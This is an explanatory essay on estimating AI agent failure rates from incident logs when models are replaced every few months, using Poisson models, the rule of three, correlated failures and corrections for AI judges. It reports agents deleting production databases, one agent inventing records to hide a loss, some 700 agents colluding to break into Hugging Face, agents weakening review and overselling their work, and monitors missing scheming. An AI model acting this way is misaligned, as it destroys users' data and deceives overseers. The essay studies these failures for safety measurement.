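# Learning AI failure rates from incident experience when models keep changing

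## What is an AI failure rate, and why is it hard to learn when models change?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, edit files, send messages or make purchases for a person or firm. Agents sometimes cause harm with those tools, and insurers, regulators and developers want to know how often. An agent's failure rate is the expected number of harmful behaviours of a stated kind per unit of use. For cars and boilers, people estimate such rates by counting past accidents and dividing by the miles driven or years in operation. This is harder for AI agents because developers release new models so quickly that they may retire a model before there is enough data to estimate its failure rate.

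In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Suppose a firm wants to know how often its own coding agent destroys data. The agent runs 20,000 tasks a day, and the firm switches to a new model every two months, so each model handles about 1.2 million tasks. If one model causes six data losses in that time, its observed rate is five per million tasks. The firm then has to decide how much of that figure carries over to the next model.

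### Behaviour, severity and exposure

An incident is one recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The PocketOS deletion drew wide press coverage, and the AI Incident Database groups several articles about it under a single incident number, including *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). A failure rate should count the deletion once, because the number of articles measures public attention.

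Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, measured in tasks, sessions, conversations or miles. A failure count can mislead badly without it. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed the disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) that four companies testing self-driving cars in California recorded between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was 0.593 per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's.

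The behaviour also needs a precise definition. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes lost files. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes and then invented some 4,000 records to cover the loss. Defining the failure as "destroys data" leaves unclear whether the Replit incident is one failure or two, and whether a deletion counts if a backup restores everything within the hour. If a firm decides these questions differently from one month to the next, its measured failure rate will change even though the agent hasn't.

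Rating severity raises the same difficulty, because it usually takes human judgement. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews by video, with human reviewers scoring the recordings. On the same batches of interviews, one reviewer flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than the other. That is a large difference, given that the smoothed rate of critical failures never rose above 6.3%.

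The unit of exposure can change the failure rate by orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent Claude Code, found about four turns in a typical session and around ten agent actions in each turn, or roughly 40 actions a session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public interface appear irreversible. If each of the firm's tasks is one session and both figures apply to it (a rough assumption, since the second covers agents of every kind), the same six incidents give very different rates per task, per action and per irreversible action.

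| Unit of exposure | Amount in two months | Rate with six incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1.2 million | 5 per million |
| Actions | 48 million | 0.125 per million |
| Irreversible actions | 384,000 | about 16 per million |

The number of actions per session can change between models, so no fixed factor converts a failure rate per session into one per action. Suppose the next model takes 80 actions in a session and loses data eight times per million sessions. Its failure rate is then 60% higher per session than the previous model's, but 20% lower per action, at 0.1 per million actions. An insurer that charges by the session should raise its price, while a developer who cares about the safety of each action can fairly report progress.

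### The Poisson model

Even with the definitions settled, six incidents do not prove that the true rate is five per million. Chance alone would have produced four in some periods and nine in others. The usual description of this chance is the Poisson model, which applies when failures occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If λ is the failure rate and x the exposure, the number of incidents N satisfies

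mean of N = variance of N = λx.

The average incident count equals the failure rate times exposure, and the variance of the count equals that average. With a true rate of five per million and 1.2 million tasks, the firm should expect six incidents, with a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. Any count from 2 to 11 would be unremarkable, which corresponds to estimated rates from 1.7 to 9.2 per million.

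Real incident counts often vary more than a Poisson model assumes, which is that the variance equals the mean. When Pan and colleagues fitted a Poisson model to the California data, the variance was about twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, and under the plain Poisson model the fall was nearly two standard errors from zero. After they allowed for the larger variance, it was indistinguishable from no change. Failure counts for AI agents probably have the same problem, since every running copy of a model shares the same weaknesses and one altered tool can cause a cluster of failures in a day.

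A second way to handle chance is to state a prior, which is the probability distribution for a rate before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. Say the firm's earlier models lost data between 3 and 12 times per million tasks. Its prior for a new model might put most of the probability in that range. If the new model then completes 200,000 tasks without a data loss, simple division gives a failure rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The posterior moves toward the low end of the range but stays above zero. This estimate depends on the prior being reasonable, and here the prior comes from models the firm no longer uses.

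### What can change the rate

The Poisson model also assumes that the rate is constant. Nonstationarity means that the rate changes while the data are being collected. At least four things can cause this for an AI agent: changes in the AI model, the software and permissions around it, the tasks and users, and the safeguards.

A version is one released model, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, and a family is the line of versions that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. A change of model normally has a date. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) treats each version as a separate system that behaves the same way from release to retirement. This simplification is reasonable, and most of the statistics require it, but it can fail because a developer can alter the model it serves under an unchanged name, as Zhang and Esposito point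 out.

The software around the model supplies its instructions, tools and credentials. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent in the PocketOS case ran into a credential mismatch during routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing. If the agent's credentials had reached only that copy, it could not have deleted the production database, whichever model it used. The effects of the model and the software are also hard to separate in experiments. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair faulty online services, some models made changes they should not have made in a quarter to a third of their failures, and others in about a tenth. These results reflect each model together with its surrounding software, so they don't isolate the model's share of the difference. Firms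 can date their own software releases, but they often don't log small edits to a prompt or configuration file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that even minor prompt changes can alter what an agent does.

Tasks and users also change, with no release date to mark when. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. This shift is unwelcome for a firm worried about losing data, because an agent working on running systems has more chances to destroy something important. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. Anthropic saw no jumps when new models were released, which suggests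 that users and the product were changing along with the models.

Safeguards include human approval of each action, restricted permissions and automatic monitors. An operator knows when it installs a safeguard but may not notice when the safeguard falls out of use. According to the same study, new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. A firm with a stable staff could therefore lose much of its human review over a year, even if no model, program or written rule changed.

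Zhang and Esposito offer one of the few measurements of how much an AI system's performance changes outside dated releases. They followed the interviewing agent from March to August 2026, through 2,611 scored interviews and three dated software releases. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% and then fell to 2.5%. The estimated size of the weekly change in their overall quality index was about the same whether or not they excluded the intervals that contained a release (0.086 standard deviations against 0.075). Much of the undated change came in a single step in late May, which nothing in the log of production releases explains. An unlogged change, a silent update by the model's developer or a different mix of candidates could each have caused it, and there isn't enough data to determine which did. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covers one agent and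 fourteen rounds of scoring, but it shows that a list of release dates can miss a large part of the change in an agent's performance.

### The pace of releases

The dated changes alone come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol in September. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, 3.6 Flash in July, 3.7 Flash in August, 3.8 Flash in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. These dates come from Ozer and colleagues, who tested 44 versions from six families. Twenty-eight of those versions appeared between January and October 2026, or about one per family every two months. The true pace was faster, because the list omits some releases, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the version behind the PocketOS deletion.

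A firm does not have to switch models as soon as a new one is released. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was still on offer in late 2026, and a firm that stayed with it would have a long, readable record. The firm would also have missed more than a year of improvements, possibly including safety improvements. Most of its competitors, and most of an insurer's customers, will not wait to switch. Trout and colleagues conclude that frontier AI changes too fast for actuarial models, which will always lag behind the systems in use, and that an insurer's private data on past losses will quickly lose its value.

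### Noise against bias

That conclusion may go too far, because old data can be somewhat wrong and still be useful. The current version's record is about the right system, but it is short, so the estimate is noisy. The records of older versions are long, but they describe systems with different failure rates, so the estimate is biased. Statisticians put both faults on one scale with the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

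mean squared error = variance + squared bias.

For a rate that comes from dividing a Poisson count by exposure, the variance is λ/x. Suppose the firm's new version has a true rate of 5 per million tasks and has been running for ten days, or 0.2 million tasks. Its predecessor had a true rate of 8 and ran for 1.2 million tasks. In units of failures per million tasks, squared:

- New version's own record: 5/0.2 + 0² = 25
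- Predecessor's record: 8/1.2 + (8 − 5)² = 6.7 + 9 = 15.7

On day 10, the old version's record gives the firm a better estimate of the failure rate than the new version's record does. The two errors become equal around day 16, when the new version's record has grown to about 320,000 tasks. By the end of the two months, the new version's record has an error of 4.2 and is clearly more accurate.

Pan and colleagues take the stricter view that a claim about reliability needs results from the exact configuration in use. Any change then requires retesting the parts it affects, since the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. This is sound advice for certifying a system before it receives dangerous permissions. But using it to estimate a rare failure rate means eliminating bias however noisy the estimate becomes, which is the worse choice for the first fortnight in the example.

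The example assumes knowledge the firm would not have. The firm can estimate how noisy each record is from the counts and the exposure, but the old record's bias depends on the new version's true failure rate, which is what the firm is trying to learn. If the predecessor's rate had been 15 instead of 8, the old record would have given the worse estimate from the third day on. Adding records from even older versions would not remove the bias, because more such data would reduce the variance but leave the bias unchanged or increase it.

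## How much can one version's own record show before it is replaced?

A version's own record has no bias of this kind, so its only weakness is that it is short. Its precision depends on the number of incidents in it. Under the Poisson model, a count of N incidents has a standard deviation of about √N, so the relative error of the estimated rate is √N/N, or 1/√N. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which gives

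N = (1.96/margin)².

The table shows how many incidents a firm needs for each of three margins, and how long they take to accumulate if it runs 20,000 tasks a day with one failure per 100,000. That failure rate is twice the one the firm observed for data losses.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Incidents needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 77 days |
| ±20% | 96 | 480 days |
| ±10% | 384 | over 5 years |

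The firm replaces its model after about 60 days, before it reaches even the loosest of these margins. By then it would expect 12 incidents and a margin of 57%. At its observed rate of five per million, it would need about five months to record 15 incidents.

The formula also slightly understates the uncertainty when incidents are few. An exact Poisson calculation for 15 incidents gives an interval from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it. For the firm's six data losses in 1.2 million tasks, the interval runs from 1.8 to 10.9 per million, so the firm can't tell whether this version loses data once in 500,000 tasks or once in 100,000.

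Comparing two versions takes even longer. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the firm needs about 49 incidents from the old version and half as many from the new one. If the old version fails once per 100,000 tasks, the firm must run each version for about 245 days. If incident counts vary more than they would under the Poisson model, as they did for Waymo and Pony AI, the number of incidents needed rises in proportion to the variance, so a variance of twice the mean doubles it.

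### Records with no incidents

A firm that sees no incidents at all before it changes models can still work out how high the true rate might be. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record over n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

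The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1.2 million clean tasks, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 2.5 per million. To claim a rate below one per million, it needs 3 million clean tasks, which would take 150 days. One incident during that time raises the requirement to 4.7 million tasks, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

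The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use. Among versions whose true failure rate is exactly 3/n, one in twenty would still complete n tasks without a failure. Calculating the probability that a particular version's rate is below the bound requires a prior.

Heavier use shortens the wait. A developer whose model handles 10 million sessions a day passes 3 million in about seven hours, and OpenAI, which monitors its own agents, can count failures over far more use than a typical customer can. For a developer, then, time matters less than whether it notices the failures and whether its sessions are independent trials.

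### Older results on very low failure rates

Safety engineers met the same arithmetic decades ago, in a harsher form. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing would justify such a claim for software. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, they showed, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

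t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000, and showing a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion hours without a failure. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, tests that resemble real use, and an assessor who starts with no opinion about the rate. Under these assumptions, a version that has just completed 1.2 million tasks without a failure has only an even chance of completing another 1.2 million without one.

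A more favourable prior does not solve the problem. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. They assumed that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and noted that a changing probability would require even more testing. The 114-year figure also assumes that 10,000 units running side by side provide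 10,000 times as much evidence as one.

Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them brings less benefit. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it had not.

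Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk, so the software must not change in any way that matters during the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

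The rates that concern the firm are less extreme. Showing that an agent loses data less than once in a million tasks takes months, while demonstrating the aircraft requirement takes millennia. But the version will be replaced in two months. One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to make up the difference. A firm worried about its data can similarly keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

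### Copies that fail together

All these calculations treat tasks or miles as independent trials. That is doubtful for an AI model, because its copies share the same weaknesses and often the same tools.

Even programs written by different people tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by another more likely. Copies of a single AI model have much more in common than those 27 programs.

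The effective sample size measures how much information this costs. Suppose n sessions fall into groups of size m, such as all the sessions that use one tool on one day. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions in the same group. The n sessions then carry about as much information as

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent sessions. If r is 0, every session counts in full. If r is 1, each group succeeds or fails as a whole and counts only once. Ten million sessions in groups of 1,000 with r = 0.01 carry the information of about 910,000.

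Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when groups are large. When failures are rare, the correlation r is roughly the probability that a session fails given that another session in its group has failed. With r = 0.01 and groups of 1,000 sessions, each failure is therefore accompanied by about ten others on average. Because failures come in batches of about eleven, the record contains about one eleventh as much information as it would if sessions failed independently.

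Applying the rule of three to the effective sample size gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate after ten million sessions, again in groups of 1,000, with no failures.

| Correlation r | Effective sessions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 0.3 per million |
| 0.001 | 5 million | 0.6 per million |
| 0.01 | 910,000 | 3.3 per million |
| 0.1 | 99,000 | 30 per million |

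The bound changes a hundredfold over a range of correlations that the firm could not distinguish. Estimating r requires several clusters of failures, and a version with six incidents in total won't have enough. The firm may also not know how to group sessions, since they can share a customer, a tool or a badly worded instruction. It can at least log these shared features so that it can see which failures had a common cause.

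### One failure or 700?

Failures cluster most when agents influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were based on several models and meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

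The estimated failure rate is 700 times higher if the attack counts as 700 failures rather than one. If there were 20,000 agents, for example, counting each participant as a failure would give a rate of 3.5%. The margin of error would be only 7% of that rate if the 700 agents had acted independently, but they were responding to the same messages, so that margin is far too narrow. Counting the attack as one failure would give a rate of 1 in 20,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 3,600.

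How to count incidents depends on what the rate is for. An insurer covering the damage to Hugging Face would count one event and use the number of agents to help describe its size. A developer might want to know how likely an agent is to join an attack that other agents have already started. The 533 agents are informative about that, though only for similar circumstances. Many agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which gave them a shared reason to look for ways to cheat.

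It is clearer to split the rate into two parts:

expected participants per test = probability that an attack starts × average number of agents that join.

Wijk and colleagues provide a good deal of evidence about how readily agents joined this attack. But there is only one event from which to estimate how often attacks start, no matter how many transcripts the investigators read. That event also can't be assigned neatly to one version's record, because agents based on different models took part.

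### When independence is in doubt

An assessor who does not know the correlation can still include uncertainty about it in the estimate. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which few assessors could defend in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 70% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, or confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

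Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this worst prior is a cautious reading of the evidence, not a description of what the assessor thinks. It changes with the claim, so the prior that is worst for a claim about the failure rate may not be worst for a claim about completing the next thousand tasks without failure.

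Suppose the firm is 70% confident that its new version loses data at most once per million tasks, and it wants to claim a rate below 2.5 per million. The worst prior puts 70% of the probability at exactly one per million and the other 30% just above 2.5 per million. If tasks are independent, the firm's confidence in its claim after n million clean tasks is

0.7e⁻ⁿ / (0.7e⁻ⁿ + 0.3e⁻²·⁵ⁿ).

This comes to 93% after 1.2 million tasks and keeps rising toward certainty.

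Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when the assessor is not sure that tests are independent. They added one quantity to the usual model, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If it is higher than the overall failure rate, failures cluster and so do successes. In their examples, the assessor gave a 5% probability to clustering and 5% to the opposite pattern, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. As tests without failures accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose, peaked and then fell toward zero. The doubt about clustering caused the fall, and the doubt about alternation had no noticeable effect.

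The same thing happens to the firm if it assigns a 1% probability to its tasks being positively correlated. It takes that 1% from the 30% it had assigned to a failure rate above its limit.

| Clean tasks | Confidence if tasks are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 93% | 90% |
| 3 million | 99.5% | 77% |
| 5 million | over 99.9% | 32% |

The fall follows from the worst case that the doubt allows, in which the tasks are perfectly correlated and the version fails on either all of them or none. Its failure rate of just over 2.5 per million is then the chance that it fails on all of them. Such a version almost always produces a clean record, whatever the length, so more clean tasks do nothing to rule it out. A good version with independent failures at one per million would probably have failed at least once in 5 million tasks. A longer clean record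 therefore increasingly favors the perfectly correlated version as the explanation.

Even a very small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure probability. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao considered a system that had passed 100,000 tests without a failure. When they assumed independence, the 99% upper bound was 4.7 per 100,000. Allowing a 0.35% probability that the results were positively correlated raised it to about one in ten, roughly 2,000 times higher.

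One objection is that no real agent always fails or never fails. Salako and Zhao reply that this worst case stands for ordinary problems with the evidence. The test cases may be easy, or the procedure that checks the results may miss failures. Either problem can give an unreliable system a long clean record, and the assessor needs other evidence to rule both out. The reply is convincing as a warning, but 32% is the least confidence consistent with the stated beliefs, not a realistic estimate for the firm. The model also describes thousands of copies running side by side only roughly, because it assumes that each outcome depends directly only on the one before it and that the pattern of dependence never changes.

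A real possibility that the system has no faults can stop confidence from collapsing. Salako and Zhao consider this plausible for simple nuclear protection software but not for self-driving cars that rely on machine learning, and AI agents are surely closer to the cars. A few failures can also stop the collapse, because a record that contains both failures and successes can't come from a perfectly correlated system. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty as later successes accumulate. This takes much more testing, because every failure is also evidence of a higher failure rate, and it won't happen if the assessor's initial doubt about independence is too strong.

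A firm with a clean record may therefore learn more by checking the record than by running the same agent for longer. It could plant known failures among the logged sessions and count how many its monitor catches. If the monitor misses half of them, a clean record is much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it would be if the monitor caught them all.

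## What do logs of agents at work show?

Logs of what an agent did in each session are the best source of failure rates because they contain both the failures and the exposure. Another AI model now usually looks for the failures, since nobody can check millions of sessions by hand. Two sets of logs published in 2026 suggest very different rates of misbehavior by coding agents.

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

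In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce looked for two behaviours in about 8,600 real sessions. One was weakening review, in which an agent reduces scrutiny of its own work without the user's permission. The other was overselling, in which an agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the session's record supports.

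More than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (*SWE-chat*, 2026) built the dataset from developers who work in public code repositories and chose to install a logging tool. It holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

Transluce's judge model, Claude Opus 5, used a written rubric to record whether the behaviour occurred in each session and whether it was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production. Weakening a review with the user's informed approval did not count, and honest mistakes could not be severe. If the severity was unclear from the transcript, the judge had to mark the case as not severe. Transluce tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions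 and compared the results with a small set labelled by hand. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the strongest argument against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and Transluce used the disagreements to revise the rubrics again.

| Behaviour | Public sessions, any severity | Public sessions, severe | Transluce's sessions, any severity | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
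| Weakening review | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 1.9% represents about 95 of 4,990 public sessions. If those cases were independent, the margin of error would be about 20% of the rate. But a single user accounted for 41 of them. A rough way to allow for this is to count the cases from each user, cᵢ, and compute

effective number of incidents = (Σcᵢ)² / Σcᵢ².

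Two other users had six severe cases each, five had two and thirteen had one. Transluce's breakdown does not assign the remaining 19 or so cases to anyone. Even if each came from a different person, the formula gives 95²/1,805, or about five. Applying the 1.9% to a different group of users therefore relies on about as much evidence as five independent incidents would provide, and the margin of error is nearly as large as the rate.

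Transluce suggests that this user had so many cases because their sessions contained explicit rules about code review. An agent can only weaken a review in a session that has one, so sessions with some form of review would be a better unit of exposure. The rate per such session must be higher than 1.9%.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in March 2026 on the coding agents its staff use. The company's monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It assigns a category and severity level within 30 minutes and sends suspicious cases to people for review. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

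In five months OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's run). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI designed for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

There were at most 100 moderate alerts per million trajectories, or 0.01%, if "tens of millions" is cautiously read as 10 million. The rate at which Transluce found severe weakening of review in public sessions is 190 times that upper limit.

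### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the gap could come from who used the agents and for what. Transluce applied the same rubric and judge to both of its datasets, yet found severe weakening of review in 1.9% of public sessions and in at most one of its own 3,671 sessions, a rate about 70 or more times lower. Baumann and colleagues warn that SWE-chat reflects early adopters and may not represent coding-agent users in general. OpenAI's figures come from its own employees, who work under the company's rules and on its systems.

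The measured rates also depend on the threshold for counting a case. In the public sessions, including cases that were not severe multiplies the rate of weakened review by about eight and the rate of overselling by 19. A company whose staff must read every alert has a practical reason to set a high threshold. If OpenAI's monitor had raised alerts in 1.9% of 10 million trajectories, staff would have received about 1,250 alerts a day.

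Definitions of failure also differ. OpenAI's monitor checks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules, and an agent can exaggerate its test results without breaking a security rule. A much looser definition can give a very high rate. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, although most of those turns presumably involved nothing worse than a poor answer.

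Finally, a session and a trajectory may not cover the same amount of work. SWE-chat contains about 13 user prompts per session. If a trajectory covers the work on one prompt, and 1.9% of sessions contain one failure each, then about 0.15% of trajectories contain a failure.

These differences are large enough to explain the whole gap even if OpenAI's agents behave no better. Because of them, the firm worried about its data can't use either figure as its own failure rate.

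### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An AI judge misses some failures and raises some false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean sessions that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true failure rate, the observed rate p is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term is the failures that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

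θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a sample whose true labels are known.

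Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of sessions and catches 80% of real failures. The true rate then depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 99.5% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 98.1% | 0 |
| 98% | −0.1% |

At 99% specificity, the judge raises about 49 false alarms in 4,990 sessions, so around half of the 95 flagged sessions are clean. At 98.1%, false alarms alone would produce all 95. Below 98.1%, the formula gives a negative rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this limitation. A negative result means the specificity estimate is too low for these sessions or the observed rate of flags is low by chance.

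A judge that works well on common events can be useless for rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when classifying pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper as similar or not. A judge of sessions with the same specificity would flag 3.2% of clean sessions, more than the entire 1.9%.

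Measuring a judge's specificity precisely takes a lot of labelled data. By the rule of three, a judge must review about 300 clean sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its specificity is at least 99%. A hundred sessions would not be enough, because a judge with a specificity of 98.1% has a 15% chance of raising no false alarms in that many.

In Transluce's own sessions, the judge found severe weakening of review in at most one of 3,671, so its specificity on those sessions was almost certainly above 99.8%. If it was equally reliable on the public sessions, false alarms explain very little of the 1.9%, and the true rate is about 2.2%, assuming 80% sensitivity. But it may have been less reliable on the public sessions, because those with elaborate review rules give it more to misread. Sensitivity is harder to estimate. Transluce found that its judges had difficulty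 with lies of omission, and measuring how many cases they missed would require people to read many unflagged sessions.

The study of AI reviewers also carries these uncertainties into its final estimate. It randomly resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time, and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. The equivalent for SWE-chat would be to resample whole users. About 37% of the resamples would leave out the user with 41 severe cases, so the interval would be suitably wide.

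### What a count of zero is worth

The correction doesn't help when a judge flags nothing. If the judge also has no false alarms, the formula gives a rate of zero for any sensitivity above zero. If the sensitivity is zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and the true rate could be anything.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a working system close to that extreme, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. An AI judge had often recorded such problems, but the check did not use those notes because it was set up to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In another batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found, or 22%.

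For OpenAI's zero, a perfect monitor and independent trajectories would give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million, or 0.3 per million, at 95% confidence. If the monitor catches only a share s of the most serious cases, the bound becomes

3/(s × 10 million).

| Share of serious cases caught | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 per million |
| 50% | 0.6 per million |
| 22% | 1.4 per million |
| 10% | 3 per million |
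| 1% | 30 per million |

According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the share of cases its monitor misses in real use. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is useful evidence, but only about cases that people noticed. If employees had reported 30 cases, for example, catching all 30 would suggest that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of cases like those. A scheming agent would try not to be noticed, so the monitor may be least sensitive to the behaviour that the top severity level is meant to capture. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

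Events later in 2026 showed that the zero was weak evidence about new models. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after retraining the model and adding a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. The Hugging Face break-in also happened in July.

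The July account suggests one reason the older record did not carry over. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying. Some of the good behaviour in the earlier logs may have reflected a lack of persistence, which developers were working to remove. Longer runs also give a model more time to fail. If a new model's runs are 50 times as long and its hourly failure rate is the same, a bound of 0.3 failures per million trajectories becomes 15 per million.

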